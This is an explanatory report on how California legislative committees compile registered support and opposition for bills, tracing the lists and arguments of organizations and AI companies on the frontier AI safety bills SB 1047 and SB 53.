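# Registered support and opposition on California's SB 1047 and SB 53

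## How does an organization register a position on a California bill, and who can read its letter?

An organization that wants to influence a bill in the California Legislature usually sends a position letter, which states whether it supports or opposes the bill and why. Legislative staff then list the organization in a bill analysis, a public document that explains the bill before a committee hearing or a vote of the full house. These lists are the bill's registered support and opposition, though an organization can appear in them without registering as a lobbyist. The Legislature posts the analyses online but not the letters, so for most bills the lists are the main public evidence of organizations' positions.

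Lists of this kind exist for SB 1047 (2024) and its narrower successor, SB 53 (2025), two bills on the safety of AI models by Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat.

### The two bills

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, would have regulated the companies that train the most powerful AI models. In its final form, it mainly covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. The state attorney general could have sued them over catastrophic harm. The bill's sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. In California, a sponsor is an outside group that proposes a bill or formally backs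 it, while the legislator who carries the bill is its author. The Senate passed SB 1047 by 32–1 in May 2024, and two Assembly committees approved it by 8–0 and 9–1 in June and July, according to *CA SB1047* (2024), a page on the bill-tracking service LegiScan. Both houses approved the final text at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, places lighter duties on the same kind of company. Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a framework describing how they have adopted national and international standards and industry best practice. According to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the law also creates a channel for reporting critical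 safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, protects whistleblowers and lets the attorney general seek civil penalties. Its sponsors were Encode (formerly Encode Justice), Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project. The bill passed the Senate 37–0 in May 2025 and the Assembly 59–7 on 12 September, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 29–8 the next day (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025). Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly one year after he vetoed SB 1047.

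### From the portal to the printed list

Organizations usually submit letters through the position-letter portal, also called the Advocates Portal, which the Legislature opened in 2019. The sign-up form asks whether the applicant is a lobbyist, but people who aren't can also use the portal. *How to Submit a Letter of Support*, a guide from the anti-hunger group Nourish California, shows the process screen by screen. The applicant gives a name and an email address, then picks an organization from a list or adds a new one.

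To file a letter, the filer enters the bill number and the system selects the latest version of the text, according to the California Senate's official instructions, *Position Letter Portal*. The filer then chooses which client the letter represents and who should receive it; the system ticks the committees and the author's staff by default. Next, the filer gives the stance and a subject line and uploads the letter as a file. For a coalition letter, which several organizations sign together, the filer ticks a box for each signatory.

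Chris Micheli, a Sacramento lobbyist, names the four common positions on a bill in Capitol Weekly's *Practical tips for working with committee staff*: support, oppose, support if amended, and oppose unless amended. Some committees leave the last two, which are conditional, out of their lists of support and opposition.

According to *Position Letters*, a page from the California Assembly's housing committee, the portal lets an organization choose among the committees where the bill is active at the time, and the letter becomes available to the committees it selects. An organization that follows a bill through several committees may therefore have to file several times.

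Letters are due about a week before the hearing in the committees that heard the AI bills. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *2025-2026 Committee Rules* set the deadline at noon on the Tuesday of the previous week. The Assembly Judiciary Committee sets the deadline at seven calendar days before the hearing, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Welcome to the Senate Standing Committee on Judiciary* sets it at noon on the preceding Tuesday. All three committees may leave a late letter out of the analysis, though the Assembly privacy committee's staff have explicit discretion to mention one.

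Micheli says that staff read the letters. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the Democrat who chairs the Assembly privacy committee, also told one of its hearings, "We do read all the letters submitted," according to a transcript from CalMatters, a nonprofit news organization that covers the state government.

Besides the letters, staff get names from the bill's author, who fills in a worksheet for each committee. The Assembly Judiciary Committee expects its worksheet to list all known supporters and opponents. Staff then write the analysis, and the committee publishes it about a day before the hearing.

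People can also state a position at the hearing. When the Assembly Judiciary Committee voted on SB 1047 on 2 July 2024, the chair explained that each side had two main witnesses, with about two minutes each, and that anyone else could give a name, an organization and a position (transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary*, 2024). An organization that first states its position at the hearing won't be on the list printed in the analysis, which has already been published by then.

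### How a list can omit a position or keep an old one

Both AI bills went through the same six committees. Four were policy committees, which judge a bill's substance: Governmental Organization and Judiciary in the Senate, and Privacy and Consumer Protection and Judiciary in the Assembly. The other two were the Senate and Assembly Appropriations committees, which judge cost. Each committee makes its own rules about which supporters and opponents to list. The published Assembly rules cover the 2025–26 session, so they applied to SB 53 but not necessarily to SB 1047, and several of the Senate policies are from 2026. The rules are therefore more useful for understanding how errors get into the lists than for establishing exactly how staff compiled each one.

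The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) does not list support or opposition in its analyses, so it sets no deadline for letters. It keeps the letters it receives as part of its record. The lack of listed positions in its analyses is therefore not evidence of how contested a bill was.

Conditional positions are harder, because committees disagree about them:

- The Assembly Judiciary Committee has to note only letters that clearly indicate support for, or opposition to, the current version of the bill. Staff may include other letters but need not.
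- The Senate Human Services Committee lists neither "support if amended" nor "oppose unless amended". The Senate Elections and Constitutional Amendments Committee's *Policy on Support and Opposition Letters* excludes conditional positions too.
- The Senate's newer privacy committee, which heard neither AI bill, splits the pair. Under the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *Committee Policy on Letters of Support and Opposition* (2026), staff count "oppose unless amended" as opposition and leave out "support if amended".

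That last rule tilts a list toward opposition, because it counts conditional opponents but leaves out conditional supporters. It also means that an organization could be listed as an opponent in one committee's analysis and be missing from the next, even though its "oppose unless amended" letter hasn't changed. The same Senate privacy committee reviews conditional letters for its analyses and keeps them in the bill file, even if it leaves their senders off the list.

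Coalition letters make the lists of supporters and opponents hard to count. For the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, whoever files a coalition letter through the portal must enter each organization individually, and staff may leave out any that the filer forgets. The Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee asks for a named person for each signatory and may leave out an organization without one. The Senate Human Services Committee asks for each organization's logo and signature but may still list the letter as one entry. A letter from ten organizations can therefore appear as ten names or one. A long list may reflect many organizations deciding separately to write, or a single sign-on campaign.

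An organization's letter may address an outdated version of a bill. According to LegiScan's histories, legislators amended SB 1047 eight times between March and early July 2024, with more changes in August, and amended SB 53 seven times. If an organization sends nothing new, the Senate's privacy and elections committees both assume that its position stands, so it can remain listed as an opponent even after amendments have resolved its objections. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee may also keep a letter about an earlier version if staff think it is still relevant.

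The Senate Human Services Committee, by contrast, requires a new letter after a substantial amendment. If the bill author's office does not supply updated letters before the floor vote, the floor analysis (the one prepared for the full house) states that staff could not verify support and opposition, and it lists no supporters or opponents. The elections committee presumes that old positions continue, but warns that an organization may be dropped from the list if it does not confirm its position after amendments.

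The time for filing letters can be tight, as it was in SB 53's last days. LegiScan records amendments on 2 and 5 September 2025, a return to the Assembly privacy committee on 8 September and a committee vote on 11 September. Under that committee's ordinary rule, letters for a hearing on 11 September were due at noon on 2 September, three days before the final amendments. Unless the committee set a special deadline, nobody could have filed a timely letter on the final text, and staff decided whether to include any newer position in the analysis.

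### Who can read the letters

The letters would settle many of these doubts, and they are legally public. The Legislative Open Records Act of 1975 gives people a right to inspect legislative records unless an exemption applies. People send written requests for Assembly records to the chair of the Assembly Rules Committee, which normally answers within three days during the session and ten days outside it, according to the California Assembly's *Legislative Open Records Act*. A committee that withholds a record during the session has four working days to justify the decision in writing. It must cite an exemption or show that the public interest in secrecy clearly outweighs the interest in disclosure, according to the section of the act that Public.Law reproduces.

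A letter filed with a committee is open to the public, but an email to one senator's office may stay private. The exemptions from disclosure, in the text published by Counsel Stack, cover correspondence with individual legislators and messages from private citizens, except as section 9080 of the Government Code provides. That section requires each committee to keep its records on a bill in an official file, and the California Assembly tells requesters that the public is guaranteed access to committee records on legislation.

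Anyone can get the letters on SB 1047 and SB 53 by asking for them. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lets the public inspect and copy its files in its office by appointment. Committees may send older records to the California State Archives, whose bill files can include letters of support and opposition.

Legislative staff usually release letters on request, but one bill at a time, which is manageable for two bills but hard to do for a whole session. Lawmakers consider more than 2,000 bills a year, and each can draw dozens of letters, CalMatters reported in March 2026. CalMatters wanted to collect the letters as they arrived and publish them in Digital Democracy, its free database on the Legislature, which otherwise relies on positions inferred from bill analyses and brief hearing testimony. CalMatters requested direct access to the portal under the open-records act,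 and the Legislature refused.

CalMatters turned to requesting letters in bulk. CalMatters (2026) reported that the Assembly took until May 2026 to hand over the letters it had received between 1 January and 10 February, and that by then many of the bills had moved to the other house, changed heavily or died.

In February 2026, two Assembly members introduced bills that would have required the Legislature to post position letters online. Greg Wallis, a Republican, introduced AB 2063, and Bauer-Kahan, whose committee had analysed both AI bills, introduced AB 2557. Wallis's bill would have started with bills introduced in the 2027–28 session, according to his office's announcement, *Assemblymember Greg Wallis Introduces Bill to Increase Transparency in California’s Legislative Process*. Bauer-Kahan's applied to each current session, according to the digest in CalMatters' *AB 2557* (2026). Neither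 would have put the SB 1047 letters online. Supporters included Common Cause California, a good-government group that counted at least ten states already posting such letters, and Jerry Hill, a former senator who complained that some committee staff slant their analyses.

Both bills sat in the Assembly Rules Committee without a hearing. The committee's chair, Blanca Pacheco, favoured better access "without requiring legislation", her spokesperson told CalMatters. Steve Glazer, another former senator, had also doubted in March that the Legislature needed a law, but he concluded that its leaders should just publish the letters. The bills missed the 29 May deadline for leaving the Assembly (Cai, 2026, *California Lawmakers Reject Lobbying Transparency Bills to Explore Other Options*). In late July, LegiScan's *CA AB2557* (2026) still showed no action on Bauer-Kahan's bill after 21 February,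 and the two-year session has since ended.

Cai reported that by early June 2026 the Assembly was working with its technology staff to find out whether it could adapt the portal for public use. Pacheco's office had told CalMatters that privacy, accessibility and cost had to be addressed first, and that a larger rebuild might need its own funding. The office gave no date for opening the letters to the public.

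## Who registered for and against SB 1047 in 2024?

In April 2024, committee staff listed more than four supporters of SB 1047 for every opponent. By 2 July, 47 organizations were registered in favour and 173 against. The number of supporters had barely changed, but more than a hundred startups had joined the opposition in the second half of June. Many probably joined through one letter from Y Combinator, a company that funds and trains startups.

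The counts below come from the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), and the Assembly Judiciary Committee's analysis, which CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) reproduces.

| Position | Senate Judiciary, 2 April | Assembly Privacy, 18 June | Assembly Judiciary, 2 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 41 | 39 | 47 |
| Support if amended | 0 | 2 | 3 |
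| Oppose | 9 | 19 | 173 |
| Oppose unless amended | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Concerns | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The July figures leave out duplicates. The staff list has 48 entries in support and 178 in opposition. Panoplia Laboratories appears twice among the supporters, once misspelled, and five business groups appear twice among the opponents, mostly because of small differences such as "&" for "and". The supporters also include one unnamed individual.

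The table stops at 2 July, before some of the best-known companies sent letters about the bill. Floor analyses followed on 21, 23 and 28 August, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), and the table's counts exclude any positions added in them.

### The supporters

Most supporters were AI safety organizations or small technology companies. The safety organizations included the Future of Life Institute, Redwood Research, FAR AI, and student groups at Harvard and MIT. The companies included the AI startups Elicit and Imbue, and investors such as Lionheart Ventures and Mythos Ventures. A few supporters are harder to categorize, such as Chapman University and White Space Marketing Group.

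Labor and civic groups were a minority of the supporters, though more joined over time. In April, the Senate Judiciary Committee's staff wrote that "labor organizations" supported the bill, but the only one on their list was a district council of the Iron Workers union. The Latino Community Foundation and the California council of the Service Employees International Union (SEIU) had joined by June. Consumer Watchdog and TechEquity Collaborative, which campaigns for technology's benefits to be shared fairly, had joined by July.

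Thirty-three of the 47 supporters in July had signed the same letter. One version of the Assembly Judiciary analysis names them all. They include nearly all the startups and investors that supported the bill, and most of the safety groups. The other 14 supporters include the three sponsors, both unions and all the civic groups. The signatories wrote that leading AI researchers had warned of severe consequences for public safety and national security, and asked California to ensure that the few companies building extremely powerful models took reasonable care.

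The civic groups backed the bill for different reasons than the safety groups, which emphasized catastrophe. The Latino Community Foundation wrote mainly about the power of a few large technology firms and about CalCompute, the public computing cluster that would have been planned under SB 1047. Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, likewise argued that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled the computing power and large models that smaller companies needed.

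Critics still treated the supporters as a single network. Fortune (2024) reported in July that the Center for AI Safety received money from Open Philanthropy, a funder tied to effective altruism, a movement that focuses heavily on existential risk from AI. When someone posted a list of supporters with such ties, Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan, replied, "EA just doing EA things." That may fairly describe some of the safety groups, but it doesn't explain why the SEIU, the Iron Workers or Consumer Watchdog registered their support.

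### The opponents

The nine opponents in April seem to have sent only two letters between them. Staff described the opposition as the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, and "a coalition of industry associations". The nine names were:

- four technology trade groups: the Chamber of Progress, TechNet, the Computer and Communications Industry Association, and the Software and Information Industry Association;
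- three general business groups: the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), the California Manufacturers and Technology Association, and the Civil Justice Association of California;
- two groups from advertising and market research: the Association of National Advertisers and the Insights Association.

In its letter, the coalition argued that California should follow federal guidance and warned of inconsistent state laws. The Chamber of Progress argued in its own letter that the bill would entrench the largest AI developers by treating new models less favourably than models built on existing ones.

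All nine were still on the list in June, along with ten new names. Some had an obvious interest in technology, such as the Consumer Technology Association and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group. Others had little apparent connection to AI: the California Land Title Association, the California Fuels and Convenience Alliance, the firms Acclamation Insurance Management Services and Allied Managed Care, and the Flasher Barricade Association, a trade group for companies that supply roadwork barriers. These names may have come from a letter CalChamber wrote for a coalition of trade associations, which would explain why such unrelated groups were listed, but staff did not print the signatories.

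The July list added 154 opponents. Six were chambers of commerce or other regional business groups, and about eight were think tanks or advocacy groups, including the R Street Institute and ALEC Action. The remaining 140 or so were companies and investors, mostly startups. They included Y Combinator, the large venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and businesses such as TaxGPT, Circle Medical and Zapier.

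The Assembly Judiciary Committee's staff said Y Combinator wrote "on behalf of dozens of AI startups". The staff did not say which startups had signed that letter and which had written separately, so the number of letters behind the 140 names is unknown. One letter accounted for 33 of the supporters, and Y Combinator's accounted for an unknown but probably larger number of opponents. The difference between 47 supporters and 173 opponents therefore overstates how many more opponents than supporters decided on their own to write.

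Many of the startups would also have had no direct duties under the bill. Senator Wiener told the Senate committee that this was true of the vast majority of AI startups, because the requirements applied only to developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train. Y Combinator still objected to the bill's indirect effects, fearing that large developers would stop releasing open models, which other companies can download and build on.

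### Names that vanished or moved

Five supporters on the April list were missing in June: the Future of Life Institute, the Foresight Institute, ForHumanity, Imbue and the Iron Workers' council. All five were listed again on 2 July. The analyses include no explanation for the gap. None of the five is among the 33 signatories of the joint letter. The Future of Life Institute probably had not dropped its support in June, since it was back on the list two weeks later.

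BSA, a trade group for software companies, was listed as "oppose unless amended" in June but was not listed in any category in July, even though staff still described the amendments it wanted.

The line between the conditional categories was also unclear. In one version of the July analysis, staff wrote that Q8 Empowering Change, a nonprofit that promotes inclusive AI development, would support the bill if it were amended, but they listed it under "oppose unless amended" at the end of the same document. Either label is defensible, because Q8 wanted the bill to focus entirely on CalCompute, which would have meant dropping most of the bill.

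Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, was listed as "support if amended" because it wanted a stronger bill. It asked for independent review of developers' safety findings and a limited right for injured people to sue. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, was listed the same way in June and July, as was the American Economic Liberties Project starting in July.

### Were any frontier developers on the lists?

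No frontier developer was listed in April or June. Two were listed on 2 July: Google under "oppose unless amended", and Meta as the only entry under "concerns". IBM, which builds its own AI models but is not usually counted as a frontier developer, was listed as an outright opponent. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI were not on any of the three lists.

Microsoft had written about the bill. CalMatters reproduces two versions of the July analysis. In what appears to be the earlier one, staff summarized objections from Microsoft, Google, the Stanford Center for AI Safety and the Berkeley AI Research Lab. The other version quotes Y Combinator and CalChamber's coalition instead, and credits "industry leaders" with a suggestion that staff had credited to Microsoft, with no explanation for the change. Neither version lists Microsoft or the two university centres as having a position, so it is unclear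 whether the Stanford and Berkeley researchers meant to oppose the bill on behalf of their institutions.

An organization missing from the lists may still have lobbied. Lobbyists and their employers register separately, with California's Secretary of State, and report what they spend, so a company can pay lobbyists to work on a bill without appearing in an analysis.

### What the companies wrote

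Google and Microsoft both objected to liability for what other people did with their models. By 2 July, Google had argued that developers should not be liable for actions beyond their control, because they can install safeguards but cannot anticipate every misuse by a third party. According to the committee's summary, Microsoft called such liability unfair and hard to put into practice. The company favoured encouraging developers of lower-risk systems to adopt safety measures voluntarily.

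Meta's letter to lawmakers was harsher than the label "concerns" suggests. Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer, wrote that the bill would make the AI ecosystem "less safe", according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, which tracks media law for the Council of Europe. Sherman also said the bill relied on nonexistent standards and endangered the open-source models that startups and small businesses used. The bill did give companies a reason to be cautious about releasing models openly, although the June amendments limited the shutdown requirement to copies the developer controlled.

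The three companies wrote long letters, but LAist reported that these, like the companies' public statements, barely mentioned the bill's whistleblower protections. Google declined to comment on those provisions.

Y Combinator made four main complaints in its letter for the startups:

- People who misuse a language model should be responsible for the harm, not its developer.
- The threshold of 10^26 computing operations was arbitrary and might not track a model's risks.
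- The required "kill switch" could amount to a ban on open-source AI.
- The wording was so vague that it might later cover existing software, such as Google's search algorithm.

The last complaint is the weakest, given the bill's $100 million cost threshold. The second was more widely shared. Mozilla, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which promote open-source AI, told Wiener in a joint letter that the computing thresholds would become obsolete, according to IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*. None of the three was on the July list. Andreessen Horowitz was on it, but staff left its arguments out of their summary of the opposition.

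In August, OpenAI wrote to Wiener that it wanted the federal government to regulate AI safety and warned that the bill could drive companies out of California, as Fortune (2024) reported on 26 August. Wiener called the warning about companies leaving a "tired argument", since the bill would cover companies that served Californians wherever they were based. He agreed that Congress would ideally act on AI safety, but complained that OpenAI had not criticized what the bill did.

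*SB 1047 final takes and also AB 3211*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposed testing OpenAI's reasoning by asking whether the company would support an otherwise identical federal law. The post also asked critics who had said that SB 1047 would give OpenAI a permanent monopoly whether they still believed it. OpenAI's opposition is evidence against the idea that the bill favored the largest developers, but it isn't conclusive, because a company can misjudge its interests or oppose a law that hurts it, even if the law hurts its smaller rivals more.

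Anthropic was the most favourable of the five. In an August letter to Governor Newsom, it judged that the amended bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but added that it was not certain and still found some parts concerning or ambiguous. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, a copy of Wikipedia's article on the bill, quotes the wording. The letter fell short of a full endorsement, and because it was addressed to the governor, it was not a position letter to a legislative committee.

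Other prominent people took sides outside the lists. Wiener's office publicized support from AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in a press release on the California Senate's website. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, backed the bill partly for its whistleblower protections, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024). Eight members of Congress asked Newsom to veto the bill, and Representative Nancy Pelosi called it "well-intentioned but ill informed".

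### CalChamber's final appeal

The California Chamber of Commerce's coalition made its fullest public case against SB 1047 in August, in a floor alert, a short letter urging legislators to vote a particular way. The *Floor Alert* called the bill "fundamentally flawed" and said that no amount of clarification could fix it. This was firmer than Google's July position of "oppose unless amended."

The coalition objected mainly to the bill's approach to liability. It compared an AI developer to an engine maker who must guarantee that nobody will ever build a dangerous car with the engine. It said the risk would stop developers from releasing large models openly, which would hurt the startups, small businesses and academics who relied on them. It also objected to using computing power and cost to decide which models to regulate, since a cheaper model could be just as dangerous. This is a serious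 objection to the threshold, but it is in tension with the complaint that the bill reached too far, because a rule based on capability could have covered more developers.

Some of the coalition's specific objections were weaker. It said the definition of "critical harm" could include automated phishing campaigns. The definition required mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage or something of comparable severity, so ordinary phishing would not have qualified. The coalition also objected to requiring data centres to predict whether a customer intended to "deploy" a covered model. The Assembly had changed "deploy" to "train" in June, which narrowed the duty considerably.

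The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) supplemented the alert with an economic forecast by Encina Advisors, which it publicized in *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy/Industry, Study Concludes* (2024). Encina predicted that substantial parts of the state's AI-related industries would close or leave if the bill passed.

### Did the trade groups speak for the developers?

The coalition's floor alert says that "many of our members" had signed the White House's voluntary commitments on AI, which leading AI companies first made in July 2023. At least some major AI companies therefore belonged to the groups behind the alert, but it does not name them. The committee analyses do not list the trade groups' members either, so these documents do not show which developers belonged to TechNet, the Chamber of Progress or the others in 2024.

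Membership is clearer for the AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta launched with more than 50 founding members and collaborators. The alliance published a letter on behalf of its members in favour of a veto. IBM had already registered as an opponent, but Meta was listed in July only as having "concerns". Meta may have hardened its position by the time of the veto campaign, or the alliance may have gone further than Meta did on its own. A group's position is therefore weak evidence of a developer's position, even when the developer is certainly a member.

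## Who registered on SB 53 in 2025, and who had changed position since SB 1047?

For more than three months after its first hearing, SB 53 had no registered opponents. The bill at first covered only whistleblower protections and CalCompute, the public computing cluster carried over from SB 1047. Senator Wiener added safety disclosure requirements on 8 July 2025, and eight days later committee staff listed six business groups as opponents. Supporters still outnumbered opponents by about six to one in September, whereas opponents had outnumbered supporters by more than three to one on SB 1047's last committee list.

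The counts below come from the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July and September analyses, both titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), and the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). They also draw on CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), which reproduces the other analyses.

| Analysis (2025) | Support | Oppose | Oppose unless amended |
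|---|---|---|---|
| Senate Governmental Organization, 25 March | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Senate Judiciary, 8 April | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Senate floor, May | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| Assembly Judiciary, 1 July | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| Assembly Privacy, 16 July | 40 | 2 | 4 |
| Assembly Privacy, 11 September | 56 | 5 | 4 |
| Senate floor, 12 September | 48 | 8 | not separated |

These counts include repeated entries. Encode appears three times on each of the two Assembly Privacy lists, so the lists name 38 and 54 different supporters. The Assembly floor analysis, Bennett's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), quotes letters from both sides but has no list of supporters or opponents.

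### How the lists grew

The first supporters of SB 53 were mostly AI safety groups, such as Redwood Research and Apart Research, along with the three sponsors and Oakland Privacy. The sponsors and their allies argued in a joint letter that AI companies' researchers would probably be the first to notice a serious danger, but that their contracts might stop them from reporting it.

Two public bodies with an interest in CalCompute, the bill's proposed computing cluster, joined the supporters in May. The Little Hoover Commission, a state oversight agency, had recommended a state-run cluster in December 2024. The University of California was the bill's preferred home for CalCompute and would have been allowed to take private donations for it. The university's representative still spoke in support on 16 July, after the bill had been expanded, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly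 Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025).

Opposition appeared as soon as the bill required developers to publish safety protocols and report incidents. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it outright. CalChamber, TechNet, the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and the Insights Association registered as "oppose unless amended". The Chamber of Progress is the clearest example of a group whose position changed with the bill's text. On 1 July staff listed it as "support if amended (to prior version)", and at the hearing two weeks later its representative said the group loved CalCompute but opposed the rest of the bill.

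Sixteen supporters joined the SB 53 list between July and September, and everyone on the July list remained. Anthropic was the only frontier developer among the 16. The California Federation of Labor Unions joined two unions already listed, and the Future of Life Institute, which had supported SB 1047, also registered. Eleven of the 16 were mainly children's, youth and privacy groups, including Mothers Against Media Addiction, ParentsTogether Action, Design It for Us and the Public Interest Privacy Center. The July list already included a smaller number of such groups, such as Common Sense Media.

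It is unclear why 11 child-safety groups backed a bill about disasters that kill or injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Staff quoted none of their letters. All are missing from the Senate's floor list, for which staff verified positions on 9 September, so they may have joined late through a single letter.

### Flaws in the September lists

Encode's three entries are "Encode", "Encode AI Corporation" and "Encode Justice", its former name. Staff seem to have copied the names as filers entered them.

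The analysis also lists the Los Angeles County Business Federation, an opponent, with the mark "(UNREG)", which it does not explain. The mark may mean that whoever filed the letter was not a registered lobbyist, since the portal asks about lobbyist registration at sign-up, but that is a guess.

A bigger problem is that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions after the amendments of 5 September, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned. The committee's staff may also have been short of time, since their summary at the front names two outright opponents while the list at the back has five.

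Some speakers at the July hearing represented organizations that are not on any of the seven lists. A representative of the Bay Area Council, a business group, opposed the bill, and one from the Abundance Network supported it.

The Senate's floor list was published a day after the Assembly committee's, but only 42 of the 60 supporters named across the two lists are on both. The Senate list includes the California Democratic Party and the Omidyar Network, which the Assembly list lacks, and omits Anthropic, probably because Anthropic's letter came too late. Senate staff probably added names to their May list, since all 27 names from it reappear. One is the Little Hoover Commission, which the Assembly privacy committee listed in neither July nor September.

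Senate staff also listed the four conditional opponents simply as opponents, so their list does not show that CalChamber had softened its position.

The Office of Senate Floor Analyses quoted the Chamber of Progress at length but left it off the list of opponents. The quoted letter criticizes a $100 million threshold for computing costs, which was in the spring version of the bill but gone by July. The supporters' letter in the same analysis is also outdated. It describes developers reporting incidents to the attorney general, but the September amendments had those reports go to the Office of Emergency Services instead.

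### Who stayed, left or moved

The table compares the Assembly privacy committee's lists from June 2024 and September 2025 for the organizations whose positions matter most.

| Organization | SB 1047, June 2024 | SB 53, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| CalChamber, TechNet, CCIA, Insights Association | Oppose | Oppose unless amended |
| Chamber of Progress, Consumer Technology Association, Silicon Valley Leadership Group | Oppose | Oppose |
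| BSA | Oppose unless amended | Oppose |
| Oakland Privacy | Support if amended | Support |
| Electronic Frontier Foundation | Support if amended | Not listed |
| SEIU California | Support | Support |
| Latino Community Foundation | Support | Not listed |
| Anthropic, California Federation of Labor Unions | Not listed | Support |

Economic Security California Action, Encode, Redwood Research and the startup Elicit backed both bills. So did the Iron Workers' council and TechEquity, now under the name TechEquity Action.

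The most notable SB 1047 supporter missing from the SB 53 lists is the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which sponsored the earlier bill. Consumer Watchdog, FAR AI and the investors Lionheart Ventures and Mythos Ventures are missing too. None of them registered against SB 53, and they may simply not have sent letters.

The opposition lost far more names. It no longer included the manufacturers' association, the Civil Justice Association, the advertisers, the land title and road barrier businesses, or the roughly 140 companies and investors from the July 2024 list. At the July 2025 hearing, the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said the line of opponents was shorter than the year before.

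Probably not much of this was a change of mind, because the two bills were so different. Besides its shutdown requirement, SB 1047 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to the digest in CalMatters. SB 53 has neither rule. Wiener told the July hearing that SB 53 was a transparency bill with no new liability for harms, and liability had been the main complaint in 2024.

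The shift by the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies fits this explanation, because they applied nearly the same reasoning to a milder bill. In August 2024 they had called SB 1047 beyond repair. In 2025 they still objected to using size as a proxy for risk, and described this as consistent with their position on SB 1047. But they praised SB 53's emphasis on transparency and expected that amendments could resolve their concerns.

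Oakland Privacy's position is harder to interpret. In 2024 the group wanted independent review and a right for injured people to sue, and the final SB 53 includes neither. If the group was content with that, it had lowered its demands. But it registered its support in March, when the bill covered only whistleblowers and CalCompute, and staff may have just kept it on the list of supporters.

BSA, by contrast, opposed SB 1047 conditionally but opposed SB 53, a weaker bill, outright. BSA may have become more opposed, or staff may have left out a condition in its letter when they recorded its position.

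### Anthropic's letter of support

In 2025, Anthropic filed a letter in support of SB 53 and urged the Legislature to pass it, going further than it had in its cautious letter to the governor about SB 1047. Bennett and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection both quote at length from the 2025 letter, which makes five main arguments.

Anthropic would have preferred a federal law to a patchwork of state rules, but wrote that AI advances "won't wait for consensus in Washington". Fortune reported that OpenAI had cited the same preference for federal law as a reason to oppose SB 1047.

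Anthropic then argued that SB 53 followed the "trust but verify" approach of the working group that Governor Newsom had set up after his veto. The bill relied on disclosure, whereas Anthropic thought SB 1047 had suffered from "prescriptive technical mandates". The company thus attributed its stronger support to a change in the bill. Verification was weaker by September, though, because the latest amendments had removed the independent audits due to start in 2030. The quoted letter doesn't mention their removal.

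Its third argument was that the bill would turn existing practice into law. Anthropic already published a policy on how it evaluates and limits risks, and detailed reports on its models, and said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had adopted similar approaches. Its fourth argument was that a law would still matter because competition could tempt developers to cut back on safety work and disclosure as models become more powerful. A legal duty would stop any of them from gaining an advantage that way. This is a good argument for the bill, but it also shows that the bill would have placed little burden on Anthropic while binding its competitors.

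Anthropic approved of the exemptions for smaller companies because it thought these companies were less likely to build powerful models and should not carry unnecessary burdens. CalChamber and its allies took the opposite view.

### The joint industry letter

CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet wrote jointly after the 5 September amendments. They thanked Wiener for "meaningful improvements" but kept their "oppose unless amended" position. Apart from the exemption for smaller developers, they had four complaints.

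Other companies often adapt a developer's model, sometimes in ways that make it riskier. The coalition wanted the bill to state that the original developer has no obligations for a model that an unaffiliated party has substantially modified. This request is reasonable, particularly for open models, whose developers cannot monitor every copy. But "substantially" is hard to define, and a loose definition would let a developer avoid responsibility for dangers that were already in its model.

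**Confidential information.** Large developers would have to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, every three months by default. The coalition called this too frequent, but that complaint is weak because the bill lets a developer propose another reasonable schedule. Its concern that hackers or foreign governments could steal the summaries is more serious. To support it, the coalition quoted the governor's working group, but the passage is about making vulnerabilities public, while these summaries would be confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. The coalition also objected to having to justify redactions in published documents.

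On whistleblowers, the coalition argued that California already protects employees who report illegal or unsafe conduct, so AI did not need its own rules. It also found the phrase "specific and substantial danger" too subjective. But existing protections mostly depend on someone having broken a law, and a developer can take serious risks without breaking one. The working group had noted, for example, that a company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may not be violating any law.

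The coalition's record also suggests that this complaint wasn't decisive. None of the three groups had registered against the bill in the spring, when whistleblower protection was its main regulatory provision. They may have been waiting, since Wiener had indicated he would add to the bill after the working group reported.

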